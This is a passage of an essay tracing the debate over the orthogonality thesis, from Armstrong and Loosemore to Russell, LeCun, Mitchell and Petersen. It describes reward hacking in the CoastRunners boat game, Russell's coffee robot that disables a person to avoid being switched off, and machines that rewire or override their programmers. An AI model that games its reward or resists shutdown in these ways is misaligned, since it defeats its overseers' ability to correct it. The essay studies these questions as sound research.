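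A determined Kantian could also resist the item about human societies. A society that makes paperclips because someone has threatened or bribed it pursues them as an instrumental goal. Its success shows that the necessary planning is possible, as does Yudkowsky's story about the aliens. The argument needs another step to show that an agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

### Agents that people could build

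Armstrong takes this further step when he discusses machines that people might actually build. He writes that with a gun to your head, you would put great effort into almost any task, although your final goal would only be to stay alive. A designer could build a similar threat into a machine by having one part check progress towards G and threaten to delete the other part, which does the thinking, if progress stops. The part that makes the threat needn't be clever. Armstrong defines goals by behaviour, so an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By this definition the machine as a whole has goal G, and it is no less dangerous to anyone in its way if, as a critic could object, the thinking part's final goal is still only to survive.

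Armstrong describes other ways to build machines of human-level intelligence. A digital copy of a person's brain would share that person's goals, however odd, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Rewards could push such goals further than any person has taken them. More speculatively, someone might take the mind of a charity worker devoted to saving distant strangers and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Or an engineer could build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of some other agent, living or dead.

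Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because people would have to reach it through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, that might not allow every goal. Large categories of goals might be out of reach, or all the superintelligences that people build might end up with one of a few goals. The second possibility is a form of the convergence view, and Armstrong argues that convergence would have to occur even when builders were trying to prevent it. A designer with immoral goals, for example, would use every available trick to stop the machine from becoming moral. Armstrong also argues that if designers can't get the goals they aim for, accidents and bugs seem at least as likely to make the results more varied as to make them converge.

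His best argument here concerns Oracles, superintelligent machines that accurately answer questions about the world. An engineer could connect an Oracle to an ordinary human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must deny that anyone could build an Oracle. A believer in convergence might accept this, and say that a machine intelligent enough to be an Oracle would see what the questions were for and refuse to answer. But then only machines with certain goals could predict the world, and they would lose that ability if their goals changed. It's hard to see what would cause this.

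Armstrong concedes that some of the other arguments are weaker. He suggests that a committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence and keep it working towards G, but this fails if the superintelligence can outwit any committee. He also says that the paper makes the thesis more likely for machines people could build, but does not prove it. For those machines, he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

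### Can reason find fault with a goal?

Danaher also objected that some goals may be too irrational for a good reasoner to keep. His example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom counts this man as intelligent, which Danaher calls "a dubious definitional game". Danaher suspects that anyone really good at prediction and planning could not remain indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

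For this man, Danaher may be right. Suppose that on Monday he books a tooth extraction for Tuesday and turns down the anaesthetic to save £50. Parfit stipulates that on Tuesdays he cares about his pain in the normal way, so on Tuesday he will gladly pay £500 for the injection he refused. He could have predicted this, and if he cares about money, he has planned badly. But the fault arises because his preferences change with the day of the week. A machine that wants the same thing every day, as a paperclip maximiser does, would never undo its plans in this way. Danaher reached no firm conclusion, and thought that we wouldn't know whether an artificial mind could have such preferences until someone built one.

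In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that facts give us reasons to act regardless of what we want, so the awfulness of agony is a reason to avoid it on any day. He also argued that the best versions of rival moral theories converge, like climbers on different sides of one mountain. Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for his work on animals and poverty, compared reasoning to an escalator in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In his account, people first learn to justify their conduct to their own group. Once they start giving reasons, they find it hard to say why outsiders' interests should count for less, and they follow the argument further than they intended.

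If such reasoning persuades any sufficiently intelligent mind, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend. Bostrom answers that an excellent planner might lack the faculty for responding to such reasons. Parfit's view leaves room for such a machine, because he distinguished having a reason from being moved by it. Singer's escalator of reason also starts among social creatures who already want to justify themselves to each other. A paperclip maximiser might produce justifications when they were useful, but it would not need to believe them.

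A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* offered a stronger version of the idea. The commenter suggested that a machine might need "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that nobody can state precisely, to improve itself beyond a certain point. This talent might also lead the machine to reject arbitrary goals until only something like the pursuit of pleasure and the avoidance of pain remains. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should lead to a shared goal any more than mathematical ability would. Another commenter added that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve its goal, while giving up that goal because it is arbitrary does not.

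The first commenter replied that this assumes an agent which already has a definite goal. Humans have a jumble of habits and half-formed values, and may have to philosophise to arrive at anything better defined. If the first superintelligences were like us in this respect, they might do the same. I think this is the most interesting reply Armstrong received, because it describes how agents could converge without acting against their own goals. It still gives no reason to expect every such mind to reach the same conclusion, but the commenter claimed only that Armstrong was too confident in calling convergence "very unlikely".

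Danaher suggested that philosophical reflection could also support the orthogonality thesis. If intelligent minds come to see every goal as optional and open to question, then intelligence would rule out hardly any goals, and something like the thesis would follow from nihilism.

### How weak are the constraints?

In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon compared Bostrom's paper with *Superintelligence*, the book Bostrom published that summer. In the paper, Bostrom had granted "some weak constraints" on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. In the book he gives the same examples, such as a simple system that can't hold a complicated goal, but calls them only "qualifications". Cannon had already objected to the word "weak" and guessed that others had too. He argued that limited memory rules out innumerable goals for any given mind, and that logic and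 physics rule out innumerable others because those goals undermine themselves. He thought that, strictly speaking, these exceptions defeat the thesis.

He is right about the numbers. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten outcomes from best to worst, and specifying one takes 22 bits. A mind with only 10 bits to store its goal can distinguish at most 1,024 rankings, or about 0.03% of the total. The fraction shrinks very quickly as the number of outcomes grows. But a mind with more memory can hold every goal that the smaller mind could, and many more. The constraint therefore affects simple minds much more than superintelligent ones, and the argument about AI concerns the superintelligent ones.

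Armstrong had in effect already answered Cannon by restricting his thesis, which leaves out unmanageably complex goals and goals about the agent's own intelligence. A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* had proposed a neater version, an "Upscalability thesis", which holds that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. Cannon accepted that final goals could vary far more than our experience of people and animals suggests, and that it could be dangerous to assume otherwise.

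### Would a superintelligence keep a foolish goal?

AI researchers who disagreed with Bostrom tended to be less patient with arguments about possible minds. In April 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, the director of the Singularity Institute, asked Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AI company Novamente, about the thesis. Goertzel replied, "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*). He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which holds that in the real world the probability of having a given goal varies greatly with level of intelligence. He thought it really unlikely that a superintelligence would have a goal as stupid as tiling the cosmos with Mickey Mice. If someone built one to calculate digits of pi, he expected contact with the world to replace that goal with a less idiotic one.

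Muehlhauser replied that he didn't understand why a machine would judge its own final goal stupid and replace it, when keeping the goal is the best way to achieve it. He said a machine whose goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary. A commenter added that plenty of intelligent people already devote themselves to pi, inventing algorithms and building computers to calculate it and writing books about it.

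Muehlhauser's reply works for a machine that consults its goals before changing them. It is less effective against Goertzel's other suggestion, that "optimization" may describe a superintelligence about as well as "eating and mating" describes a human. Goertzel may be right about this, but it gives us no reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind.

Goertzel's position was also closer to his opponents' than it sounds. He admitted that the Interdependency Thesis is compatible with the possibility claim. He hoped that OpenCog, his project for building a general intelligence, would turn out benevolent "if raised properly", but said he could not fully justify this intuition. This hope also fits the practical claim, because a machine that needs a proper upbringing does not become good through intelligence alone.

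Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, thought the popular disaster scenarios were incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a machine built to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in reward. Its programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind. Loosemore asks how the machine could dismiss the protest and still count as intelligent, since it knows that its knowledge is incomplete and that its reasoning can go wrong. It would have to believe that its conclusions are beyond question once it has reached them, a belief he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expected a real system to notice the contradiction and make itself safe.

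Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection from Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, some years earlier. Hibbard asked how a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a human face from a tiny picture of a smile. Yudkowsky thought this assumed the same ghost in the machine that he had seen in the belief in universally compelling arguments. A programmer could write code that checks the machine's plans with its makers, which Yudkowsky thought was a very good idea, but that code might contain mistakes too. For instance, if the goal is to satisfy the programmers, the easiest way to do so might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine with orders to check first would rewire them before checking.

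Loosemore's argument is a good one if the nanny's goal is to do what its programmers meant, because greater intelligence should help it see that it has misunderstood them. But if its goal is simply to maximise dopamine in human brains, it can recognise that the programmers meant something else and carry on, since it has no false belief for intelligence to correct. Loosemore never shows that this second kind of machine is impossible, and his argument does not apply to a paperclip maximiser that someone has built on purpose.

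Loosemore believed that the scenarios assumed a logical system with explicit goal statements, of which nobody had built a working example at a human level. He proposed a "swarm relaxation" system instead, which would settle its thoughts and motives by balancing many weak constraints at once, much as a network of neurons does, so that no single badly written goal could take over. He noted that about seven billion such systems already existed, meaning human beings. But those seven billion include the serial killers on Armstrong's list, so this design evidently doesn't guarantee good values either. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, subtitled *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore accepted that he had not given enough detail about swarm relaxation to deal with the matter there. Another reader of the essay replied that the scenarios were only illustrations, and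 that engineers could probably guard against any one of them but not against every failure that nobody had yet imagined.

### The book, and how much the arguments prove

*Superintelligence* brought the thesis to far more people than the paper had. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and even Goertzel, a critic, called it "celebrated" in a long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). The book spends about four pages on the thesis and offers little new in its defence. Danaher saw hardly any difference from the paper's arguments. His own view had become more practical. He still had some sympathy for the idea that moral beliefs motivate, but given the uncertainty and the possible stakes, he thought people should proceed "as if" the thesis were true, which they can do without believing it.

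Readers in the group that discussed *Superintelligence 9* disagreed about how much was left to prove. One found the thesis so obvious, apart from some technicalities, that they worried they had misunderstood the counterarguments. Another objected that humans, the only general intelligences around, don't seem to have final goals in Bostrom's sense. A third asked whether a man of very low intelligence who wants little more than food, sleep and sex would still want nothing else if magic made him a genius. The reply was that his other desires must have been there all along, or that a sensible agent would refuse any upgrade that changed its goals. The story is a fair challenge to the idea that goals stay fixed while intelligence grows. Armstrong had avoided this question by claiming only that certain agents could exist, without saying how they would develop.

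Together, the arguments make a strong case for the possibility claim. The idealised planner shows that nothing in skilled planning favours one goal over another, and none of the early critics named a large class of goals that an intelligent agent could not have. The case is less complete for physically possible agents, because Armstrong assumes that his unlimited designer would succeed. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong gives enough support for the equal-difficulty claim. A machine with a gunman inside it might waste effort on threats and supervision, and so plan less well than one that had G as its own goal from the start.

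These arguments leave the practical claim largely unproved, since it depends on how people actually train machines. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people mistake the theoretical possibility Bostrom defended for the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI.

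Armstrong had anticipated some of this. In a section of the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* that he left out of the published paper, he wrote that the thesis should narrow as people learned how AI systems would work and whether designers could give them the goals they wanted. He expected it to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first real AIs. People could still in theory build a machine with any goal, but they would know which goals it was likely to have, whether its designers had chosen those goals or caused them by particular mistakes.

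## 2014 to 2021: machine learning researchers take up the question

Armstrong had expected the thesis to narrow as people learned how AI systems would work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at how researchers were already building such systems and concluded that their methods assumed something like the thesis. He had written a standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. The 2009 edition of the textbook already cited Yudkowsky and discussed the difficulty of creating friendly AI, so Bostrom's paper was not what convinced him.

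### An objective supplied from outside

In November 2014, Russell joined a discussion on the website Edge about "the myth of AI". He thought many other contributors were attacking weak arguments, such as the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring better ones from Bostrom and others. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) worried only that machines would become very good at making decisions. A good decision, in the technical sense, is one with high expected utility, and a human designer presumably supplies the utility function. If that function leaves out something people care about, getting better at making decisions will not lead the machine to add it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reposted the passage as a description of its own position, and the research group AI Impacts later summarised it in *Stuart Russell's description of AI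 risk*. Surveys of researchers have since included questions about this argument.

Russell adds that when an outcome depends on many variables but the objective includes only some of them, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables.

For example, suppose the workshop planner has 10 kilowatts of power to divide between the press and the ventilation fans, and each kilowatt given to the press makes 9 paperclips a day. The planner's utility function counts paperclips but not air quality. A planner that picks a division at random gives the fans 5 kilowatts on average and makes 45 paperclips. One that tries nine random divisions and keeps the best makes 81 paperclips on average and leaves the fans 1 kilowatt. With 99 tries, the fans get a tenth of a kilowatt on average. A perfect planner turns the fans off, so the people in the workshop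 have ventilation only if the planner falls short of maximizing paperclips.

Russell needs the word "often." If the fans had their own power supply, the planner would have no reason to touch them. The damage occurs when the neglected thing competes with the objective for a scarce resource, and Russell does not say here how common that is.

In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and explained why ordinary progress in AI would not solve the problem. Researchers were rapidly improving methods for maximising a quantity, such as searching through possible moves in a game, and for gathering the information that this requires. Neither kind of work determines what the machine should maximise.

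This claim is narrower than Bostrom's, because Russell doesn't need to show that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. He describes one way of building machines, which he says is the usual way, and points out that improving such a machine leaves its objective unchanged. His argument therefore supports the practical claim, but only for machines built this way.

By 2019, when he published his book *Human Compatible*, Russell was calling the method the "standard model" of AI. In a New York Times article that came out the same month as the book, and which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted in part, he wrote, "Because machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, we give them objectives." He added that the more intelligent the machine, the more likely it is to complete the objective it was given.

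Russell proposed that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain about those preferences, and should learn about them from what people do. Suppose such a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 8, or −2. If it lets her decide, and she knows which case is real and will switch it off in the bad one, the expected value is 6. It therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. A machine that was certain the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by letting her decide.

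Under this proposal, intelligence helps with safety, because a more intelligent machine should be better at working out what people want. But it helps only because somebody has made human preferences the machine's objective. Russell also had to explain that he was not proposing to install his own moral code. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says he uses "value" in the economist's sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise".

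### The boat that never finished the race

During the same years, researchers collected cases of specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. Some researchers created the problem deliberately in tiny artificial worlds, including a boat race on a three-by-three grid, but the most famous case happened by accident.

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, described a faulty reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI had been training agents on this and other games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress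 around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course.

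DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular mathematical form, based on the difference in value between the positions before and after each move. Ignoring any discount for delay, this means rewarding the boat for every metre it advances and subtracting the same amount for every metre it retreats. A boat that goes in a circle then earns nothing, because it ends each lap where it began, whereas the targets gave their reward again on every lap.

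Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could learn by imitating human players, almost all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also score its attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer from many other racing games that the goal is usually to finish, though they warned that it might also learn the wrong lesson, such as that leaving the road never matters much. All of these remedies change what the agent is rewarded for, whereas more practice with the original reward would only have made it better at driving in circles.

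CoastRunners is good evidence that an agent can become competent at an objective without adopting the purpose behind it. The agent was skilful, since timing the targets while on fire is presumably difficult, and it used all its skill to score points. The case also shows that capable engineers can choose the wrong objective for a simple game and notice only after training.

The boat example can't show what a superintelligence would do. The agent had no concept of a race or of what its designers wanted, so it could not have understood their wishes and disregarded them. Someone who expects a truly intelligent machine to see the point of its task can agree that this one was not intelligent enough to do so. The example also doesn't clearly show that the agent had a final goal. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, later observed that AI systems are trained in advance on an objective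 and then carry out the task without regard to it. If so, the boat may just have acquired a habit of circling, without wanting points in any sense.

The example is still in use. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) joked that he would be remiss not to open with the boat. He defines reward hacking by contrast with a range of normal behaviour. For people trying to race, hitting targets is presumably a fair sign of getting round the course, but it stopped being one when the agent did something no racer would do. One of his remedies is to keep a system's behaviour close to the normal range while it pursues the reward.

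### The thesis as a starting point

By 2018, newcomers could find the orthogonality thesis presented as background. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) gave it one paragraph near the beginning of *AGI Safety Literature Review*, in a section on how to think about machines that did not exist yet. They conclude from Bostrom and Hume that a highly intelligent AGI would not realise that calculating pi was a silly goal and switch to pursuing art or human happiness. They describe the opposite view only as something "sometimes believed". They also repeat the exception for agents that change their goals to win trust.

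They then write that "beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". This is the practical claim, and it does not follow from the possibility claim they had just stated. Russell's account of the standard model would have helped fill this gap, but they do not use it here.

Everitt and his co-authors include a section on alternative views. It covers Eric Drexler's suggestion that AI might become superhuman through a collection of specialised tools, without any agent that makes long-term plans, and a criticism of the assumption that an AGI would be a rational agent at all. Nobody in that section argues that intelligence brings good goals. The omission is some evidence that people in AGI safety did not consider this a live question, but weaker evidence about machine learning researchers in general. Hutter had invented AIXI and supervised Legg, so he was already familiar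 with the idea.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, are more careful. They call the thesis the cornerstone of Bostrom's argument and introduce its consequences with "If it is correct". They contrast Bostrom and Hume with Parfit and Singer, who hoped that the capacity to reason might lead to moral insight. They also acknowledge that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals is only one of several options.

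But they go too far when they write that, if the thesis is correct, we should not expect "any correlation" between how intelligent a machine is and how closely its values match ours. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, though the word "orthogonal" makes it easy to misread as a claim about correlation.

Much of their chapter does not depend on the thesis. They describe CoastRunners, and a cleaning robot that might learn to remove only visible dirt because its designers checked for nothing else. They also mention a remedy that weakens the optimisation by having the system pick at random from a set of very good options instead of always taking the best one. In the workshop, a planner that chose at random from the best fifth of the divisions would leave the fans 1 kilowatt on average and still make 81 paperclips.

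Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, goes furthest in treating the matter as settled. He sorts objections to the idea that AI is dangerous into six groups, including priorities, technical and ethical objections, and answers each briefly. Of the about 35 objections in his main list, only two come close to denying the orthogonality thesis. One is that a superintelligence would be benevolent, because people have become less violent as they have grown more advanced. The other is that a machine as capable as people fear would not make the "dumb mistake" of misunderstanding what we want. The rest concern other points, for example that superintelligence is impossible or a long way off, that we could switch it off, or that regulation will prevent any problems.

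Yampolskiy replies to the first of the two that Bostrom's thesis "directly" demonstrates that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. But this sceptic denies the thesis, so citing it can't settle the argument. A year earlier, Yampolskiy had been one of the three researchers who used game theory to argue against a strong form of the thesis. They had accepted a weaker form, which is enough for his reply, but he doesn't mention the distinction.

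Another objection on his list, from Alexander Kruel, concerns the practical claim. Kruel had argued that companies will develop AI, not pick it at random from all possible minds, and that a product that is bad at understanding and doing what people mean will fail in testing or in the market. Yampolskiy answers that a product can be better than its rivals without being perfect, and that the poor quality of existing software shows how little the market guarantees. This is a reasonable reply, but in making it he concedes that the market pushes in the right direction. Kruel's argument gives a reason to expect capable products to behave well in ordinary use, even if it does not show that their final goals are good.

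Yampolskiy compares scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial and points out that AI researchers have careers and share prices to protect. Those interests are no reason to think their arguments are wrong. Some of the best-known sceptics also agreed with Bostrom that intelligence does not fix an agent's goals.

### Sceptics who agreed that intelligence brings no goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote the essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) for Edge. Another passage he wrote for the site, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), separates intelligence from goals as clearly as anything in Bostrom. Pinker writes that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He concludes that people who fear a robot takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In Popular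 Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he says the fear comes from a muddled idea of intelligence as a kind of will to power.

If goals are extraneous to intelligence, an intelligent machine need not want to rule us, but it also need not want to be kind to us. Pinker draws only the first conclusion. His argument works against people who think that intelligence itself creates ambition, but Bostrom and Russell did not think this. They argued that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. Pinker's real disagreement with them was over this thesis, which is called instrumental convergence.

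LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument at greater length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate others. Intelligence happened to help primates like us gain status, they argue, so we tend to confuse it with the desire to dominate. Their counterexamples are orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and female elephants, which cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They say an AI system has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is close to Bostrom's thesis, though Zador and LeCun, unlike Bostrom, find it reassuring.

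LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell and several other researchers replied. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange. Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, and there is a probability *h* that a person will switch the robot off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *h*. If it presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. The robot will therefore press the button however small *h* is, even if it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

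Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate, and LeCun replied that nobody would build such a robot without a safeguard in its objective. We can represent both replies by adding a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot then presses it only if *h* is greater than *c*. This easily fixes the toy problem, but Russell claimed only that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. The question is whether designers can add a penalty for every harmful shortcut in the real world. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to add each one to the objective.

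Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, giving the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell argued that Facebook must have stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, so a powerful company had done what LeCun said only a very stupid designer would do. LeCun found this unremarkable, because people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

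The Facebook case supports both Russell and LeCun, because the objective was wrong but the company could still change it. Russell feared that a more capable system would leave less room for correction. He cited fossil-fuel companies, which he said had anticipated global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers would be able to "directly modify their intrinsic objective function". Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

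Neither side claimed that a more intelligent system would acquire good values by itself. LeCun wanted safeguards, objectives that people could update, and a trainable part for teaching a machine to behave. A machine that became good through intelligence alone would need none of these. He can therefore be counted among those who accepted the practical claim, although he was one of the most prominent critics of the people who used it to argue that AI was dangerous.

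### Can a superintelligence lack common sense?

Pinker also called general AI "probably an incoherent concept" in an interview with Quillette (2018). In the next passage, which ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprinted, he says that a system that turned people into paperclips because it had only one goal would be "artificially stupid". This is hard to reconcile with his view that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, a machine can't be stupid merely for having the wrong one. Pinker adds that no technologically sophisticated society would build and empower such a system, which is a separate claim and the one that Russell's examples address. Pinker and Russell debated AI in June 2020 on the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

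Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, held the view more consistently. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, responded to Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do so by eliminating people. She thought he was imagining a machine with more general wisdom and social skill than any human but without common sense. She argued that emotions, desires and a sense of self are too closely tied to human intelligence to be easily separated from it, and she expected the same of any generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop together with its intelligence as it took part in human society and culture, rather than simply being inserted. It would then pursue them with the "common sense, values and social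 judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist".

Mitchell supports this by citing Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered that perhaps it would not. Our neurons do very fast calculations, but we can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to the arithmetic in its own circuits. So we shouldn't assume that a general intelligence would keep the speed and precision of a computer, or that a programmer could simply adjust it.

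Unlike Pinker's point about domination, this disputes the orthogonality thesis. If general intelligence can't exist without good values, then large regions of Bostrom's graph are empty. In his *Nature* review of *Human Compatible*, David Leslie similarly struggled "to identify any intelligence" in another of Russell's examples, a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic.

Russell does not seem to have answered Mitchell directly, but his 2015 essay for Edge contains a reply. He wrote that a machine's decisions may look "ineffably stupid" to an ordinary person if its utility function is badly matched to human values, however accurate its model of the world. The climate machine, like a version of Loosemore's nanny that simply maximises dopamine, may correctly register that people object but have no reason to act differently.

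Mitchell could respond that Russell has assumed what he needs to prove, since she doubts that a machine could have such an accurate model without also having something like human values. I think she conflates two things that common sense might include: knowing what people want and how they will react, which a general intelligence would surely need, and caring about what they want. A successful swindler has excellent social judgement and uses it to rob people. Swindlers also grow up in human society and culture, so a machine that developed its objectives there might still not develop good ones.

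Her argument weakens Russell's restatement more than it weakens Bostrom's thesis. Russell assumes that people supply the objective and that it stays fixed while the machine improves. If the objectives of a general intelligence develop along with its abilities, as Mitchell expects, then the standard model describes it poorly, and the evidence from a boat with a fixed score is largely irrelevant. Mitchell writes that she can't prove this, and in 2019 nobody had a generally intelligent machine to test it on. If she is right, though, LeCun's reason for optimism is wrong, because engineers could not easily change such a machine's objectives.

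## 2017 to 2026: philosophers dispute the thesis

Mitchell admitted that she could not prove that general intelligence brings good values with it. Some academic philosophers had already started looking for a proof, and others explained why they expected them to fail. Hardly any of these philosophers denied that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist in some sense. They argued about whether people were likely to create one, and about what kind of intelligence it would need to be dangerous.

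### A machine that has to work out its own goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016), a philosopher at Niagara University, points out how much the instruction "maximise paperclips" leaves open. It does not specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap when used. It also does not specify whether something still counts as a paperclip once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn any complicated final goal, and Petersen builds his argument on that concession.

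Petersen considers how anyone could learn a final goal, a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that it already had. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that people do something between the two. Someone who wants a happy life starts with a vague aim and fills in the details, checking whether the details fit with each other and with what the person knows about the world. This standard of coherence guides the person's reasoning, but it has too little content to be a goal.

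He then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent plan has to stay consistent over time. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's Tuesday example, a woman, Hortense, has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to painful surgery. A good planner instead treats its future selves as partners. Software can copy itself, split and swap memories, so a machine could not sharply distinguish its future self from a descendant that shares its purpose.

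Petersen's own next step is to argue that the designers' purposes help determine what the machine's goal is, because they aimed it at a goal just as it aims its successors at one. The machine would work out why people want paperclips and settle on making useful ones. It would also find no sharp line between its designers and other people. Eventually it would look for a goal that fits with everyone's goals, which he thinks is more or less ethical reasoning.

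The step from successors to designers is the least convincing. A woman whose parents raised her to be a dentist can understand exactly what they wanted and still become a painter. Their wishes matter to her choice only if she cares about them, and the same seems true of the machine. Two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as red and yellow do, and a machine could care less about others the more distant they were from it. Engineers can also train a detailed goal into a machine without having it reason about the goal. A neural network trained on a million labelled photographs will give some answer about staples, whether or not that answer fits human purposes.

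Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, because his argument requires several plausible claims to all be true. He takes five of them from Bostrom and adds one of his own. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give 30% overall.

He also allows an exception for a goal that can be specified exactly, such as making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size, because the machine would have nothing to learn about it. If a goal that simple can drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". With this exception, his argument does not refute the possibility claim. It does count against the equal-difficulty claim, since it implies that a complicated inhuman goal is harder to give a machine than a complicated humane one. The odds he gives imply that the practical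 claim is more likely true than false.

### Goals that do not survive reflection

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, was a friendlier critic. His *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) examines the combination of orthogonality with instrumental convergence, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had described before Bostrom. Häggström tests the framework for problems with self-reference, physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motives. He calls the resulting criticisms "far from conclusive" but thinks they should make people more cautious about the framework's predictions.

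Some self-referential goals, such as wanting to be stupid, are a problem for the thesis. Armstrong had set them aside as exceptions, but they are not rare. For every ordinary goal, such as making thumbtacks, there is another that adds being stupid. Counting goals is therefore a poor way to decide whether "more or less any" goal is compatible with high intelligence. A better defence of the thesis is that these exceptions give no reason to expect a benevolent machine, since an intelligent machine could still have the ordinary goal of making thumbtacks.

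The physicist Max Tegmark argues that as a machine improves its picture of the world, it may find that its goal refers to nothing. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AGI that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. This case is awkward for the usual argument that machines protect their goals, because the machine can no longer use its old goal to choose a new one. Intelligence does eliminate a goal here, but it doesn't supply a better one, and a humane goal that relied on a confused idea of personhood could be lost in the same way.

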